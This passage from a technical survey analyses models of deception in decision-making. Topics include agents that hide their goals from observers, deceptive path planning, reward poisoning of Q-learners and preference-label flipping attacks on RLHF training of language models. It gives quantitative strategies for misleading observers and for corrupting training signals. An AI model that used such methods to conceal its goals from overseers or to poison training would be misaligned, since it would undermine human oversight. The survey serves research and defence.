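In the model of Zhang and colleagues, the offender tries to guess where officers are from what he sees at his current metro station and from an imperfect idea of their routine. An anchoring bias pulls his estimate of the officers' movements toward a uniform distribution, which gives him a false belief about the patrols that accurate information could correct. By contrast, the offender in the model of Wu and colleagues has no such belief to correct. His reward also does not depend on what anyone believes, unlike the "belief-induced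 reward" that Ornik and Topcu (2018), in *Deception in Optimal Control*, use to model an agent who hides its intentions.

Even the paper's own definition of deception fits the model poorly. The conference version calls the offender "deceived" in the sense that he "expects to receive more rewards due to cognitive biases" while his actual rewards are minimised. In the two-action example, however, he undervalues both actions. One could object that felt values and rewards are on different scales, but converting the felt values into the sure rewards he would accept in exchange gives 2.28 for $a$ and 2.03 for $b$, still below the true 2.3 and 2.5. He is wrong about which action is better, but he doesn't expect a larger reward than he will receive.

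The definition also makes deception hard to separate from ordinary deterrence. Patrol hours reduce the offender's true gain whether or not he is biased, and an offender with perfect judgement would have good reason to avoid a heavily patrolled corner. The patrols mislead him only to the extent that the police place them differently because they expect him to misjudge his options. In the two-corner town, that difference is less than three minutes in ten hours.

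## Deceiving an observer about an agent's goal

The offender in the patrol model knows where the patrols are but misjudges what each street is worth to him. Ornik and Topcu instead study a deceiver who tries to make the target believe something false. In their running example, a robber (the deceiver) wants to reach one of three banks. The police (the target) see every step he takes but don't know which bank he is heading for, and they want to find out so that they can set a trap there. The target is also called the observer, since the police only watch and draw conclusions.

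### Adding the observer's belief to the state

The model starts from an ordinary MDP and adds three things. The belief space $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of things the observer may believe about the deceiver. In the example it has three members, one for each bank. The update rule $f(s,B,a,B')$ gives the probability that an observer who believes $B$, and sees the deceiver take action $a$ in state $s$, will believe $B'$ at the next step. The belief-induced reward $L(s,B,a)$ is what the deceiver receives, and it depends on the observer's belief as well as on the state and action. If $g^*$ is the robber's real goal, his reward is

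$$L(s,B,a)=\begin{cases}+10&\text{if } s=g^*\text{ and }B\ne g^*\\-10&\text{if } s=g^*\text{ and }B=g^*\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

He collects it at each step he is at the bank, so he wants to stay there for as long as the police are wrong.

A problem with two opposed parties normally calls for game theory. Ornik and Topcu avoid it by giving the police no choices. Their belief changes by a fixed rule, and the trap follows automatically from the belief. For the robber, the belief is then one more feature of the situation that his actions can change, just like his position. He can treat the pair $(s,B)$ as a single state, with transition probabilities

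$$\bar T\bigl((s,B),a,(s',B')\bigr)=T(s,a,s')\,f(s,B,a,B'),$$

where $T(s,a,s')$ is the transition probability of the original MDP. The best he can do from each pair satisfies the usual Bellman equation, here with a fixed number of steps and no discounting:

$$V_t(s,B)=\max_a\Bigl[L(s,B,a)+\sum_{s',B'}\bar T\bigl((s,B),a,(s',B')\bigr)\,V_{t+1}(s',B')\Bigr].$$

The best deceptive policy is therefore an ordinary optimal policy on the product space $S\times\mathcal{B}$, and standard methods can find it. The robber will sometimes take a step that brings no immediate reward because it moves the police toward a belief that will bring him reward later, just as he would take a detour around a wall. The planning problem is larger, however, because the number of states is the number of positions times the number of beliefs.

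All this depends on an update rule that uses only the current position, belief and action. Ornik and Topcu first give a more general rule, in which the new belief may depend on everything the observer has seen. Against such an observer, the robber would have to include the whole history in the state.

They define deception as any use of knowledge about $L$ and about how beliefs change to choose a better policy. This definition is so broad that it includes honest behavior, such as a driver signaling before a turn because she knows that what other people believe affects her. The breadth doesn't matter in the bank example, where the robber profits only if the police are wrong. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a narrower definition, in which deceptive strategies deliberately induce false beliefs in an observer, who need not have any reward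 of their own.

### What the deceiver may not know

The robber needs to know what the police believe now, how their beliefs change, and how those beliefs affect his reward. Ornik and Topcu treat each gap in his knowledge as a separate problem.

If he can't see the current belief, he knows only half of the state. He can still keep a probability for each possible belief and revise it with the update rule:

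$$\Pr\nolimits_{t+1}(B)=\sum_{B'}\Pr\nolimits_t(B')\,f(s_t,B',a_t,B).$$

He then maximises the average of $L$ over these probabilities. This makes the problem a "mixed-observability" MDP, which is generally hard to solve exactly because the plan has to cover every possible set of probabilities rather than just three beliefs.

If he doesn't know how the police learn, he may still know that their update rule belongs to some set $\mathcal{F}$. Ornik and Topcu have him choose the policy that does best against the worst rule in the set, and they allow the worst rule to change from step to step. This makes the problem easier to compute and also covers some observers who remember the past, as long as their probabilities stay within the set.

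Ignorance about $L$ is the easiest to handle. If the reward can vary from one visit to the next, the worst case for each combination of state, belief and action is the lowest reward possible there. The robber replaces $L$ with these values and solves the original problem.

### The cops-and-robbers simulation

In the simulation, the robber moves one tile at a time on a grid or stays still. At each step, the police keep their current belief about his target with probability 0.9. Otherwise, they switch to a bank that he approached with his last move, choosing at random if there are several. Standing at a bank counts as approaching it, and if he approached no bank, they keep their belief.

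Without any police, the best policy would be to take the shortest path to the bank and stay there. Against this observer, that policy's average reward approaches −10, because the police eventually identify the bank with certainty and the robber then loses 10 at every step he stays. The optimal deceptive policy averages about 3.9 per step over runs of 2,000 steps. Under this policy, the robber walks to his bank and stays until the police realize it is his goal. He then heads for another bank until they believe that one is his goal, then goes back to his own.

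The update rule explains most of the robber's average of 3.9 per step. The police take about ten steps to discover his real goal. He earns about 100 in that time and loses 10 at the step when they discover it. Misleading them again takes at least ten more steps on average, during which he earns nothing. If getting back took no extra time, he would make 90 in 21 steps, or about 4.3 per step. An average of 3.9 implies rounds of about 23 steps, so he can't walk far before turning back. With a general update probability $p$, the same calculation gives $10(1-p)/(2+p)$, which never exceeds 5 because a lower $p$ slows the police equally in discovering his real goal and in believing a false one.

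The gap of about 14 between the direct policy's −10 and the deceptive policy's 3.9 overstates the value of deception. A robber who never went near the bank would get 0, and the direct policy would get about 0 if it had him leave for good once the police realized what he was doing. A fair estimate of the value of deception here is therefore about 3.9.

Ornik and Topcu then limit what the robber knows. In one version, he knows only that $p$ lies between 0.05 and 0.2. In another, he knows only that an undetected visit earns a reward between 1 and 20 per step. The true values stay at 0.1 and 10, and both cautious policies average about 3.5. A robber who can't see the current belief does worse than that, but still far better than with the direct policy. His policy in this version is approximate, and it ignores the fact that he could tell at once from a reward of −10 that the police had found him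 out.

Ornik and Topcu explain the small losses by saying that the robber has little reason to do anything except repeat the same cycle, whatever he assumes. For the uncertain reward, this doesn't fit their numbers. A robber who plans for a reward of 1 should not wait at the bank, because one more step there has a 0.9 chance of earning 1 and a 0.1 chance of losing 10, an average loss of 0.1. He would do better to keep stepping off the bank and back on, from a side where the step back also brings him closer to another bank. That would halve the chance that the police identify the right one. If the true reward is 10, this would earn at most about 3.7 per step by the same rough calculation, so it could also produce a figure near 3.5.

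Limits on the robber's movements matter only if they interfere with his deception. When Ornik and Topcu forbid him to enter one of the two false goals, he uses the other and his reward is almost as high, but it falls sharply when they forbid both.

### An observer without memory

Each round takes 23 steps, so the robber plays the same trick on the police more than 80 times in a single run. They find him at the same bank every time, and a short walk in another direction is enough to make them forget it. An observer who just counted the steps he spent at each bank would soon know which one he wanted. Ornik and Topcu acknowledge that the observer is easy to trick because it has no memory, and they leave deceiving more capable learners to future work.

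The second example has the same weakness. The observer knows where the goal is but may lose sight of the deceiver, who can take a penalty to use camouflage that hides a move with probability 0.9. The deceiver gets no reward while the observer believes he is within one tile of his true position. His best policy is to stay at the goal under camouflage until the observer notices him, walk away in plain view and then return under camouflage. The observer still believes he is where it last saw him. An observer with any memory of earlier rounds would look for him at the goal.

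The paper presents the observer only as a simple learner and doesn't call this forgetfulness a bias. But the observer has seen everything it needs to identify the bank, and the deceiver can predict how it will fail and plan around that. The police do hold a false belief, since telling them the robber's goal would correct it, though they would forget the goal again within a few dozen steps.

### Routes that hide a destination

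Path planning is the task of finding a route across a map. Masters and Sardina (2017), in *Deceptive Path-Planning*, turn it into a problem of deception, in which a convoy must reach one of several possible destinations without giving away which one. Their observer is "naive", meaning that it doesn't expect deception, and it assumes that travellers take efficient routes. At a point $n$ on a journey that began at $s$, it scores each possible destination $g$ by

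$$\text{costdif}(s,g,n)=\text{optc}(n,g)-\text{optc}(s,g),$$

where $\text{optc}$ is the length of the shortest route between two points. The score is the distance still to go minus the distance there was at the start. The lower the score, the more progress the convoy has made toward $g$ and the more probable $g$ becomes.

A step is deceptive if some false destination looks at least as likely as the real one. Every route has a last deceptive point, after which the real destination stays in the lead until the convoy arrives. To find how late this point can be, Masters and Sardina look for the place on the way from the real destination $g^*$ to a decoy $g'$ where the two have equal scores. Its distance from the real destination is

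$$\beta=\frac{\text{optc}(g^*,g')+\text{optc}(s,g^*)-\text{optc}(s,g')}{2}.$$

With several decoys, the smallest $\beta$ determines how close the convoy can get to its real destination while still deceiving the observer. Suppose the real destination and a decoy are each 10 kilometres from the start and 8 kilometres apart. Then $\beta$ is 4, so the convoy can't deceive this observer during the last 4 kilometres. If the decoy is 14 kilometres from the start instead, $\beta$ falls to 2. If the decoy lies beyond the real destination on the same road, $\beta$ is 0, because every step toward the real destination is equally a step toward the decoy.

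Masters and Sardina tested several kinds of route on 50 problems that used maps from video games, with three false destinations added to each problem. They measured how many routes were deceptive at different stages of the journey, up to the last point where deception was possible.

| Route | Average length | Deceptive halfway to that point | Deceptive just before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route | 215.9 | 40% | 12% |
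| To the decoy first, then to the real destination | 375.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Straight to the last possible deceptive point, then on | 245.2 | 76% | 74% |
| Shortest route with only deceptive steps up to that point | 248.7 | 100% | 100% |

Fully deceiving this observer therefore adds only about 15 per cent to the distance travelled, compared with 74 per cent for the obvious trick of visiting the decoy first. Masters and Sardina did not test people, and they doubt that the obvious trick would work on people for long. A person who sees the convoy pass the decoy without stopping will conclude that the decoy was never the destination. The simulated observer does not, because it calculates probabilities only from where the convoy started and where it is now. Like the police in the bank example, it ignores what happened in between.

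### Hiding a reward function

In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) extend the idea to programs trained by reinforcement learning. The observer knows a set of possible reward functions and tries to infer which one the program is pursuing. In most of the tests, each function rewards reaching a different destination. Liu and Yang's team formally state the problem using Ornik and Topcu's belief-induced reward, but they don't maximise it directly, because that would be optimal only if the deceiver's model of the observer were correct.

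They start from the values $Q_i(s,a)$ that the program has learned for each possible reward function $r_i$. For a sequence of observed moves $o$, they add up how far each move fell short of the best move for that reward function:

$$\Delta_i(o)=\sum_{(s,a)\in o}\Bigl[Q_i(s,a)-\max_{a'}Q_i(s,a')\Bigr].$$

The sum is zero if every move was optimal for $r_i$ and negative otherwise. The observer gives $r_i$ a probability proportional to its prior probability times $e^{\Delta_i(o)}$, so each move that is suboptimal for a goal counts against that goal. This observer keeps a record of the whole path, unlike the one in Masters and Sardina's model.

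Liu and colleagues give the program two ways to exploit such an observer. With the "ambiguity" model, the program considers only moves that make progress toward the real goal and picks the one that leaves the observer most uncertain. It drops false goals from the calculation once they become implausible, which prevents endless zigzagging. The "irrationality" model gives some weight to moves that make no sense for any of the possible goals.

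Liu and colleagues scored each path by the probability the observer gave the most likely false goal minus the probability it gave the real one, averaged over the path. Honest paths scored −0.24 and ambiguous ones −0.16. The irrationality model scored −0.13 at its milder setting and −0.009 at its stronger one, where some paths were more than four times as long as the honest ones. The deceptive paths made the observer less sure of the real goal, but all the scores are negative, so on average it still thought the real goal more likely than any false one.

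Liu and colleagues also showed 69 people parts of 38 paths each and asked them to estimate where the traveller was going. Participants knew that the traveller might be hiding its destination. After seeing a quarter of a path, they did little better than chance, and overall they were less accurate than the algorithm, even on honest paths. When there were five possible goals, deceptive paths made them less accurate still. The effect was weaker with three goals. In that case, after seeing three-quarters of a path, participants judged the ambiguous paths slightly more accurately than the honest ones, which Liu and colleagues attribute to noise.

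Early on, participants also tended to favour a wrong goal when the path was honest. Liu and colleagues suggest that the warning had led participants to expect a feint. If so, suspicion caused part of their error, so only the difference in error between honest and deceptive paths can count as an effect of the deception.

In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains*, Lewis and Miller (2023) found the ambiguity model ineffective for programs that learn by trial and error without a model of their surroundings. It failed because the programs explored the wrong parts of the environment during training. Lewis and Miller instead had the program behave deceptively while it was still learning, so that it explored the places a deceptive route would use.

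### An observer who expects some inefficiency

People rarely take perfect routes, and a sensible observer allows for that. Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021), in *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, assume an observer who expects the deceiver to head for a goal efficiently but with some randomness, much as in the logit choice rule. A parameter $\alpha$ sets how much randomness the observer expects. After seeing the deceiver move from $s_1$ to $s_T$, the observer gives goal $G$ a probability of approximately

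$$\Pr(G\mid s_1,s_T)=\frac{e^{V_G(s_T)-V_G(s_1)}\Pr(G)}{\sum_{G'}e^{V_{G'}(s_T)-V_{G'}(s_1)}\Pr(G')},$$

where $V_G(s)$ is higher the closer $s$ is to $G$ for a traveller of the expected kind. The exponent measures progress toward the goal, as the cost difference does for Masters and Sardina.

As before, the observer's prediction depends only on the starting point and the current position. This makes the deceiver's task much easier, because the position determines the observer's belief and the deceiver needs only the original states, unlike in Ornik and Topcu's product space, where the same position can go with different beliefs. Each state gets a penalty that is high when the real goal looks likely to the observer. For "exaggeration", in which the deceiver pretends to head for a decoy, the penalty is 1 plus the probability of the real goal minus that of the most likely decoy. Savas and colleagues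 use linear programming to find the policy with the lowest total penalty among those that reach the real goal with the highest possible probability. Because the program is linear, the solution is a global optimum, unlike the patrol hours, which were only a local optimum.

The best route depends on $\alpha$, which sets how efficient the observer expects the deceiver to be. When the observer expects near-perfect efficiency, the deceiver only has to avoid the places that an efficient traveller would pass through. When the observer expects more randomness, the deceiver has to move closer to the decoy to make the pretence convincing. If the observer expects too much randomness, deception becomes impossible because the observer treats any movement as compatible with any goal, and the deceiver might as well take the shortest path.

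Savas and colleagues tested their exaggerated routes on people recruited online. In the first study, 320 participants each saw part of a route through a small grid with two possible goals. The exaggerated routes misled them about ten times as often as the shortest route and twice as often as routes from an older method that makes small local improvements. Going to the decoy first also worked well, but like the exaggerated routes, it misled people only during the first half of the route. The statistics need some caution because the reported degrees of freedom fit 12 groups of 20 people, while the study had 16 groups.

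In the second study, 240 people saw a map with four possible goals. The new method misled them more often than visiting the decoy nearest to the real goal. It did no better than the local method on participants' first guesses, but did better when they could also name a second choice. These studies are the strongest evidence here that computed routes can give people a false belief. They don't show whether people make the particular mistake the model describes, because an observer with a good memory could also misread the first half of an unfamiliar route.

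### Observers who learn from earlier trips

An agent's goal is harder to hide over repeated trips. If a security firm sends the same cash truck out every week, an observer can compare its routes with where they ended. *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (2024) argues that earlier methods, which optimise the deception for a single path, reveal the reward function to someone who sees many paths.

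Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, tested such methods against an observer that learns. Their observer is a neural network first trained on honest routes. On each trip, it sees 40 to 60 per cent of the route and predicts the destination. Afterwards it learns the full route and the true destination and adjusts its predictions. The ambiguity model of Liu and colleagues did well at first, because the observer had seen few deceptive routes. Over 400 trips the model's advantage steadily disappeared, because it kept using much the same route and the observer learned where that route led.

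Updating the deceiver after every trip helped only partly, because each update responded to the observer's previous predictions, which had already changed. Cao and colleagues therefore add a slower adjustment to the deceiver's starting policy, made after every second trip, so that later updates can keep pace with the observer's learning. Throughout the 400 trips, the observer gave the true destination a lower probability with this method than with any other method, and the routes were only slightly longer. In a version where simulated pirates chased the deceiver to the predicted destination, the capture rate rose with every method as the observer learned, but it rose more slowly with the new one.

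The results come entirely from simulation, and the set-up favours the deceiver, who learns after each trip the exact probability the observer gave to every destination. A robber or a security firm would rarely have that information. The paper's notation also suggests that the true destination stays the same from trip to trip. If it does, an observer who remembered where the last few trips ended could predict the next destination without looking at the route.

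Cao and colleagues remove the observer's forgetfulness, but *Deceptive Planning Exploiting Inattention Blindness* (2025) relies on a weakness that psychologists have documented in people: inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain view because one's attention is elsewhere. The model combines this with rational inattention, an idea from economics in which people choose what to observe because attention takes effort, and treats the encounter as a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The paper leaves for future work a deceiver who plans far enough ahead to create, maintain and then exploit the blindness.

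## Misleading a learning agent through its rewards

The observer that Cao and colleagues tested learns from accurate feedback, because after each trip it finds out where the deceiver really went. A deceiver who controls the feedback can mislead a learner more directly through reward poisoning, which means altering the learner's rewards so that it learns the policy the deceiver wants. The target is a reinforcement learning program whose algorithm correctly finds the best policy for the false rewards it receives.

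### Q-learning

Much of the theory concerns Q-learning, an algorithm that Watkins and Dayan described in 1992. The learner keeps a table with an entry $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state. The entry estimates the total reward from taking that action and choosing well afterwards. When the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, it updates the entry:

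$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\Bigl[r+\delta\max_b Q(s',b)-Q(s,a)\Bigr].$$

The bracketed term is the difference between a new estimate, based on what just happened, and the old one. The step size $\alpha$ shrinks over time, and $\delta$ is the discount factor from the Bellman equation. If the learner keeps trying every action in every state, the table converges to the correct values, and the best policy is to take the action with the highest entry. The learner doesn't need to know the transition probabilities. But it learns what is good or bad only through $r$, so a deceiver who controls $r$ controls what the algorithm converges to.

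### The smallest change that reverses a choice

Suppose a learning program visits the shop every day and chooses between the discount, worth 2, and the ticket, worth 1 on average. Its choice today doesn't affect tomorrow's offer. With $\delta=0.8$, Q-learning converges to values of 10 for the discount and 9 for the ticket. Both values include 8 for future days, so the difference of 1 comes entirely from the immediate rewards.

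To make the program prefer the ticket, the deceiver has to close a gap of 1. It can raise the ticket's average reward by slightly more than 1 by letting just over 2 per cent of tickets win instead of 1 per cent. It can lower the discount by slightly more than 1. Or it can do half of each, which keeps the largest single change to just over 0.5.

Making the discount worse requires less interference over time than making the tickets more generous. The deceiver has to worsen the discount only when the program tries it, which happens less and less often. If the deceiver makes tickets more generous instead, it has to provide the extra reward every day, because the program now always takes the ticket.

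### Falsified costs at a reservoir

Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, work out which policies a deceiver can teach a Q-learner. They use costs instead of rewards, so the learner prefers the action with the lowest Q-value. The deceiver replaces each true cost $c(s,a)$ with a false cost $\tilde c(s,a)$, which stays the same every time the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$. Because the false costs are consistent, the algorithm still converges, but to the values that would be correct if those costs were true.

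The learner adopts the deceiver's chosen policy if and only if, in every state $s$ and for every other action $a$,

$$\tilde c(s,a)+\delta\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,V^\dagger(s')>V^\dagger(s).$$

Here $V^\dagger(s)$ is the total discounted cost of following the chosen policy from $s$, calculated with the false costs. The condition requires departing from the policy for one step to appear to have a higher total cost than keeping to it. A deceiver who can change every cost without limit can teach any policy, by picking any costs for the chosen actions and then setting the costs of all other actions high enough to meet the condition.

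If the deceiver can make only limited changes, it may be unable to make the agent learn some policies. Huang and Zhu show that changing each cost by at most $x$ changes the entries in the table by at most $x/(1-\delta)$. Let $D$ be the smallest change in the entries that would make the chosen policy look best. The deceiver must then change at least one cost by at least $(1-\delta)D$. In the shop, $D$ is 0.5, so the formula gives a minimum of 0.1, but the smallest change that works is 0.5. The formula rules out very small attacks but doesn't show that larger ones will succeed.

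The gap is just as wide in the paper's own example, a hydroelectric reservoir whose level can be full, medium or low. The learner opens or shuts the valve that feeds the turbine. Shutting it when the reservoir is full risks an overflow and carries a cost of 30, while opening it at that level earns a reward of 5. Given the true costs, the learner opens the valve at the full and medium levels and shuts it at the low level. The deceiver wants the learner to shut it when the reservoir is full.

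At the full level, the learner's entries are 8.71 for shutting the valve and −26.61 for opening it. $D$ is half the gap of 35.32, or 17.66, so with $\delta=0.8$ the minimum change is 3.532. Huang and Zhu correctly conclude that a deceiver who can change a cost by at most 3.5 can't succeed, but under the exact condition the learner is much safer. Even if the deceiver changes every cost in the table, it needs changes of 17.66. If it changes only the cost of shutting the valve at the full level, it has to lower that cost from 30 to below −5.32, so that an impending overflow is recorded as income. Huang and Zhu call consistent attacks "stealthy", but anyone who knew roughly what an overflow costs would notice this one.

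A less obvious attack falsifies the costs in one state to change behaviour in another. Huang and Zhu show that the deceiver can make the learner open the valve at the low level, where it should save water, by changing only the costs at the full level. In their example, reporting costs of 9 for shutting the valve and 40 for opening it when the reservoir is full is enough. A full reservoir then looks so costly that the learner drains the water to keep the level from rising. The reservoir stays low and earns nothing, even though all the feedback at the low level is accurate.

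The deceiver must know the true costs and the transition probabilities to calculate such an attack. Huang and Zhu also define attackers who know less, but leave a closer study of particular attackers to future work.

### Changing the environment as well

In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) let the deceiver alter either the rewards or the transition probabilities. They trace attacks on rewards alone back to 2008, before their own paper or Huang and Zhu's. Later work on poisoning regularly builds on both papers.

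Their learner maximises its average reward per step over an endless run, and the chosen policy must beat every other policy by a margin $\epsilon$. With 100 states and two actions there are $2^{100}$ policies to beat. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the deceiver needs to check only the 100 that differ from the chosen policy in a single state. For each such departure, to action $a$ in state $s$, they calculate

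$$\chi(s,a)=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\rho(s,a)-\rho^\dagger+\epsilon}{\mu(s,a)}\right\},$$

where $\rho^\dagger$ is the average reward of the chosen policy, $\rho(s,a)$ is the average reward with the departure, and $\mu(s,a)$ is the share of time the learner then spends in $s$. Lowering the reward of each departure by $\chi(s,a)$ makes the chosen policy best. The change has to be larger in states that the learner rarely visits, because a reward there has little effect on the average.

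The shop has only one state, so the deceiver must lower the discount by $1+\epsilon$. If it can also raise the ticket's reward, it needs to change each by only half that amount. This matches the general lower bound that Rakhsha and colleagues prove, which is at most half the largest $\chi$ and is smaller when the learner's actions strongly affect its next state.

An attack on rewards always has a solution, but an attack on transitions may not. If every state and action gives the same reward, changing where actions lead can't make one policy better than another. Where the rewards do differ, the deceiver can make departures from the chosen policy lead more often to a bad state. In a simulated world with four states, the attack on transitions became impossible once the required margin exceeded 0.85. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic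 and Devidze, 2020), a longer version of the work, covers a deceiver who can alter both rewards and transitions.

Against a program that is still learning, Rakhsha and colleagues use the option from the shop example that requires less interference. The deceiver worsens the feedback only for actions it doesn't want the learner to take. In their simulation, the learner came to follow the policy the deceiver wanted, and the average change the deceiver made per step fell toward zero. Attacks designed to keep the one-off change small required more change in the long run, because they also altered the feedback for actions that the learner kept taking. The guarantee relies on an effective learner, because the sooner it stops taking actions that look inferior, the less the deceiver has to interfere.

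### Limits on cheap attacks

When rewards are stored in a table, the deceiver can change each one separately. Programs that face many states usually estimate rewards from features that actions share, which can protect them. For example, if a learner models the value of a cup of coffee as a straight-line function of its size, a deceiver can teach it to buy the small or the large cup, but not to strictly prefer the medium, because a straight line can't peak in the middle.

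Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, turn this kind of obstacle into a test for linear MDPs, in which rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features. The test checks whether any rewards fit the features, leave the chosen actions' rewards unchanged and still make those actions strictly best in every state the chosen policy reaches. If such rewards exist, an attack can succeed with total tampering that grows more slowly than the number of training episodes. If none exist, no attack with so little tampering can reliably succeed, even against a standard learner with no special defences.

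Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried the test on three simulated control tasks, using linear representations that a program had learned. When the test predicted that a representation was vulnerable, the learner adopted the deceiver's policy in 97 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the task. When it predicted robustness, the attack failed in 88 to 93 per cent of cases. The representations varied between training runs, so the same task could be vulnerable in one run and robust in another. The researchers conclude that the test predicts the attack's success in the original environments, but concede that it may guarantee nothing there.

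### Filtering out false rewards

Some attacks don't aim to teach a particular policy. In *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), a paper on controlling wireless networks, an attacker waits until the learner is doing well and then reverses the sign of its rewards or shrinks them, so that the learner comes to treat helpful actions as harmful.

*Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (Maity and Mitra, 2024) proves that corrupting even a small fraction of the rewards can give ordinary Q-learning arbitrarily large errors. Because a single enormous false reward can distort an average, *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2025) has the learner keep its past rewards for each action and estimate their mean with a method that limits the influence of extreme values. The learner also rejects any estimate outside a plausible range, which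 narrows as data accumulate. If each reward is false with probability $\varepsilon$, the remaining error is on the order of $\sqrt\varepsilon$, no matter how long the learner trains.

They prove that no algorithm can avoid an error of this order, and the shop example shows why. If the deceiver replaces 1 per cent of a worthless ticket's results with a false prize of 100 dollars, the records look exactly like those of an honest ticket with a 1 per cent chance of winning that amount. The learner cannot tell the two tickets apart, so it will either undervalue the honest one by discarding the rare prizes or overvalue the worthless one by keeping them.

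The defence assumes that most rewards are genuine, so it does not protect against Huang and Zhu's attack, where every reward for a given action may be false and the learner has no genuine ones to compare them with.

### Flipped preference labels

Developers often train language models on human judgements instead of numerical rewards. In direct preference optimisation, the training data are pairs of answers, each labelled to show which one a person preferred. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies a deceiver who can flip some of these labels. In the simplified class of models it analyses, each flip shifts the training gradient (the direction in which training moves the model) by a fixed amount, whatever the model has learned so far. The deceiver has to find a set of flips whose combined shift makes training end at the policy the deceiver wants.

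Flipping labels is harder than changing a number in a cost table because the deceiver can only flip labels that already exist. The right combination may not exist, and checking whether it does is computationally hard in general. Yang and colleagues also prove that the number of flips must be at least the size of the required shift divided by the largest shift a single flip can produce. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) studies a deceiver who adds new pairs instead. According to Yang and colleagues' summary of that result, the number of added pairs has to grow in proportion to the original dataset. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) studies defence against flipped labels.

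### Deception without false feedback

In *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2023), the deceiver cannot change the rewards or transitions. It can only add messages to what the learner observes, and these have no bearing on the task. A learner that keeps a separate table entry for every situation is immune if its initial policy ignores the messages. A neural network is vulnerable because what it learns in one situation affects its behaviour in others. In simulations, the messages slowed training or, when designed to help, improved it. They could also teach the learner a false association that let the deceiver steer a simulated robot arm to the wrong place after training. Finding good messages for one simple task required training more than eight million learners from scratch.

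Anderson and colleagues build the trap into the game, also without falsifying anything. They argue that the shortcuts of game-playing programs act as cognitive biases, because each shortcut rests on an assumption about what problems are usually like. They describe three traps that violate such assumptions and test 36 programs, giving each ten attempts at every level.

| Trap | Assumption it violates | Example | Successful attempts out of 360 |
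|---|---|---|---|
| Greed | Early rewards lead toward larger ones | *SisterSaviour*, the hostage game | 14 |
| Smoothness | Good solutions lie close to other good solutions | *DeceptiZelda*, where the richer exit lies beyond deadly enemies | 4 |
| Generality | What was good before will be good again | *WaferThinMints*, where the tenth item kills the player | 235 |

Most of the programs are planners that simulate future moves, not learners, which probably explains why so many survived *WaferThinMints*. A program that works out each position afresh has no general rule about mints to apply wrongly. Anderson and colleagues suspect that the few good programs that failed use such rules, but didn't examine how those programs work.

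The program's errors resemble human bias in some respects. They are systematic, a designer can predict them, and telling the program the rules doesn't help because it already has them. The same is true of people who overweight a stated probability.

However, unlimited computation would remove the programs' errors but might well not remove the human ones. The choices of Tversky and Kahneman's students departed from the average payoffs even though the students could see them. Most of the students also shared a pattern of errors, while the programs' weaknesses depended on the algorithm. A simple greedy search succeeded in nine of ten attempts at a game called *Butterflies*, while the program that ranked first overall succeeded only twice.

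Anderson and colleagues claim that more sophisticated programs are more susceptible to traps because they rely on more assumptions. Their results offer little support for this claim. Six programs that usually place in the top five of the regular competition came 2nd, 4th, 7th, 8th, 9th and 15th out of 36, and simple search methods filled most of the bottom places.

Failure at a level doesn't prove a program fell for the trap, since the level may just be difficult. The closest thing to a control is a second version of *WaferThinMints* with an exit that wins the game immediately. Adding the exit cut the number of successful attempts from 235 to 48, although the mints were no harder to collect. Anderson and colleagues call this a greed trap because the programs left before collecting all the points they could. But Anderson and colleagues also say the programs prefer a win to a higher score,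 and leaving isn't a mistake for a program built to put winning first.

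## How bias-based and belief-based deception relate

All the models so far fit one description of how a target chooses. The target receives information about its options. A belief update turns this information into beliefs, a valuation turns the beliefs into a perceived reward for each action, and a choice rule turns the perceived rewards into a probability of taking each action. The models differ in which of these four parts is faulty and in what the deceiver can change.

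| Model | Faulty part | What the deceiver controls |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues: street offender | Valuation, with a noisy choice rule | Patrol hours |
| Zhang and colleagues: metro offender | Belief update (anchoring) | Patrols |
| Anderson and colleagues: game-playing programs | Valuation (shortcuts in the search) | Design of the game |
| Ornik and Topcu: police watching a robber | Belief update (no memory) | Its own movements |
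| Masters and Sardina: observer of a convoy | Belief update (ignores most of the route) | Its own route |
| Huang and Zhu: Q-learner | Information (false costs) | Feedback |
| Lu and colleagues: neural-network learner | Belief update (false associations) | Messages |

Deception is bias-based if it works because the target misjudges correct information, and belief-based if it works because the target comes to believe something false. The table shows that these categories overlap. The metro offender's anchoring bias gives him a false belief about the patrols, so he is deceived in both ways. A case fits only one category when the target reasons perfectly from false information, or has correct beliefs but values the options badly.

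### One bad choice with several causes

Suppose action A yields 10 with probability 0.1 and action B yields 1.2 for certain. A yields 1 on average, so an unbiased target with correct information chooses B.

A target with the prospect-theory bias from the earlier examples ($\gamma=0.6$ and an exponent of 0.88) knows the probability but gives it a weight of about 0.188. It perceives A as worth $0.188\times10^{0.88}\approx1.43$ and B as worth $1.2^{0.88}\approx1.17$, so it takes A. An unbiased target also takes A if someone told it that the probability is 0.15, because A then seems worth 1.5. Both targets lose 0.2 on average.

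Changing the amounts of money would hardly help an observer tell these targets apart, because they would make the same choice for almost any prize and certain payment. If A pays a prize $x$, the biased target is indifferent between A and a certain payment $c$ when $c^{0.88}=0.188\,x^{0.88}$, which gives $c\approx0.1497x$. The misinformed target is indifferent when $c=0.15x$.

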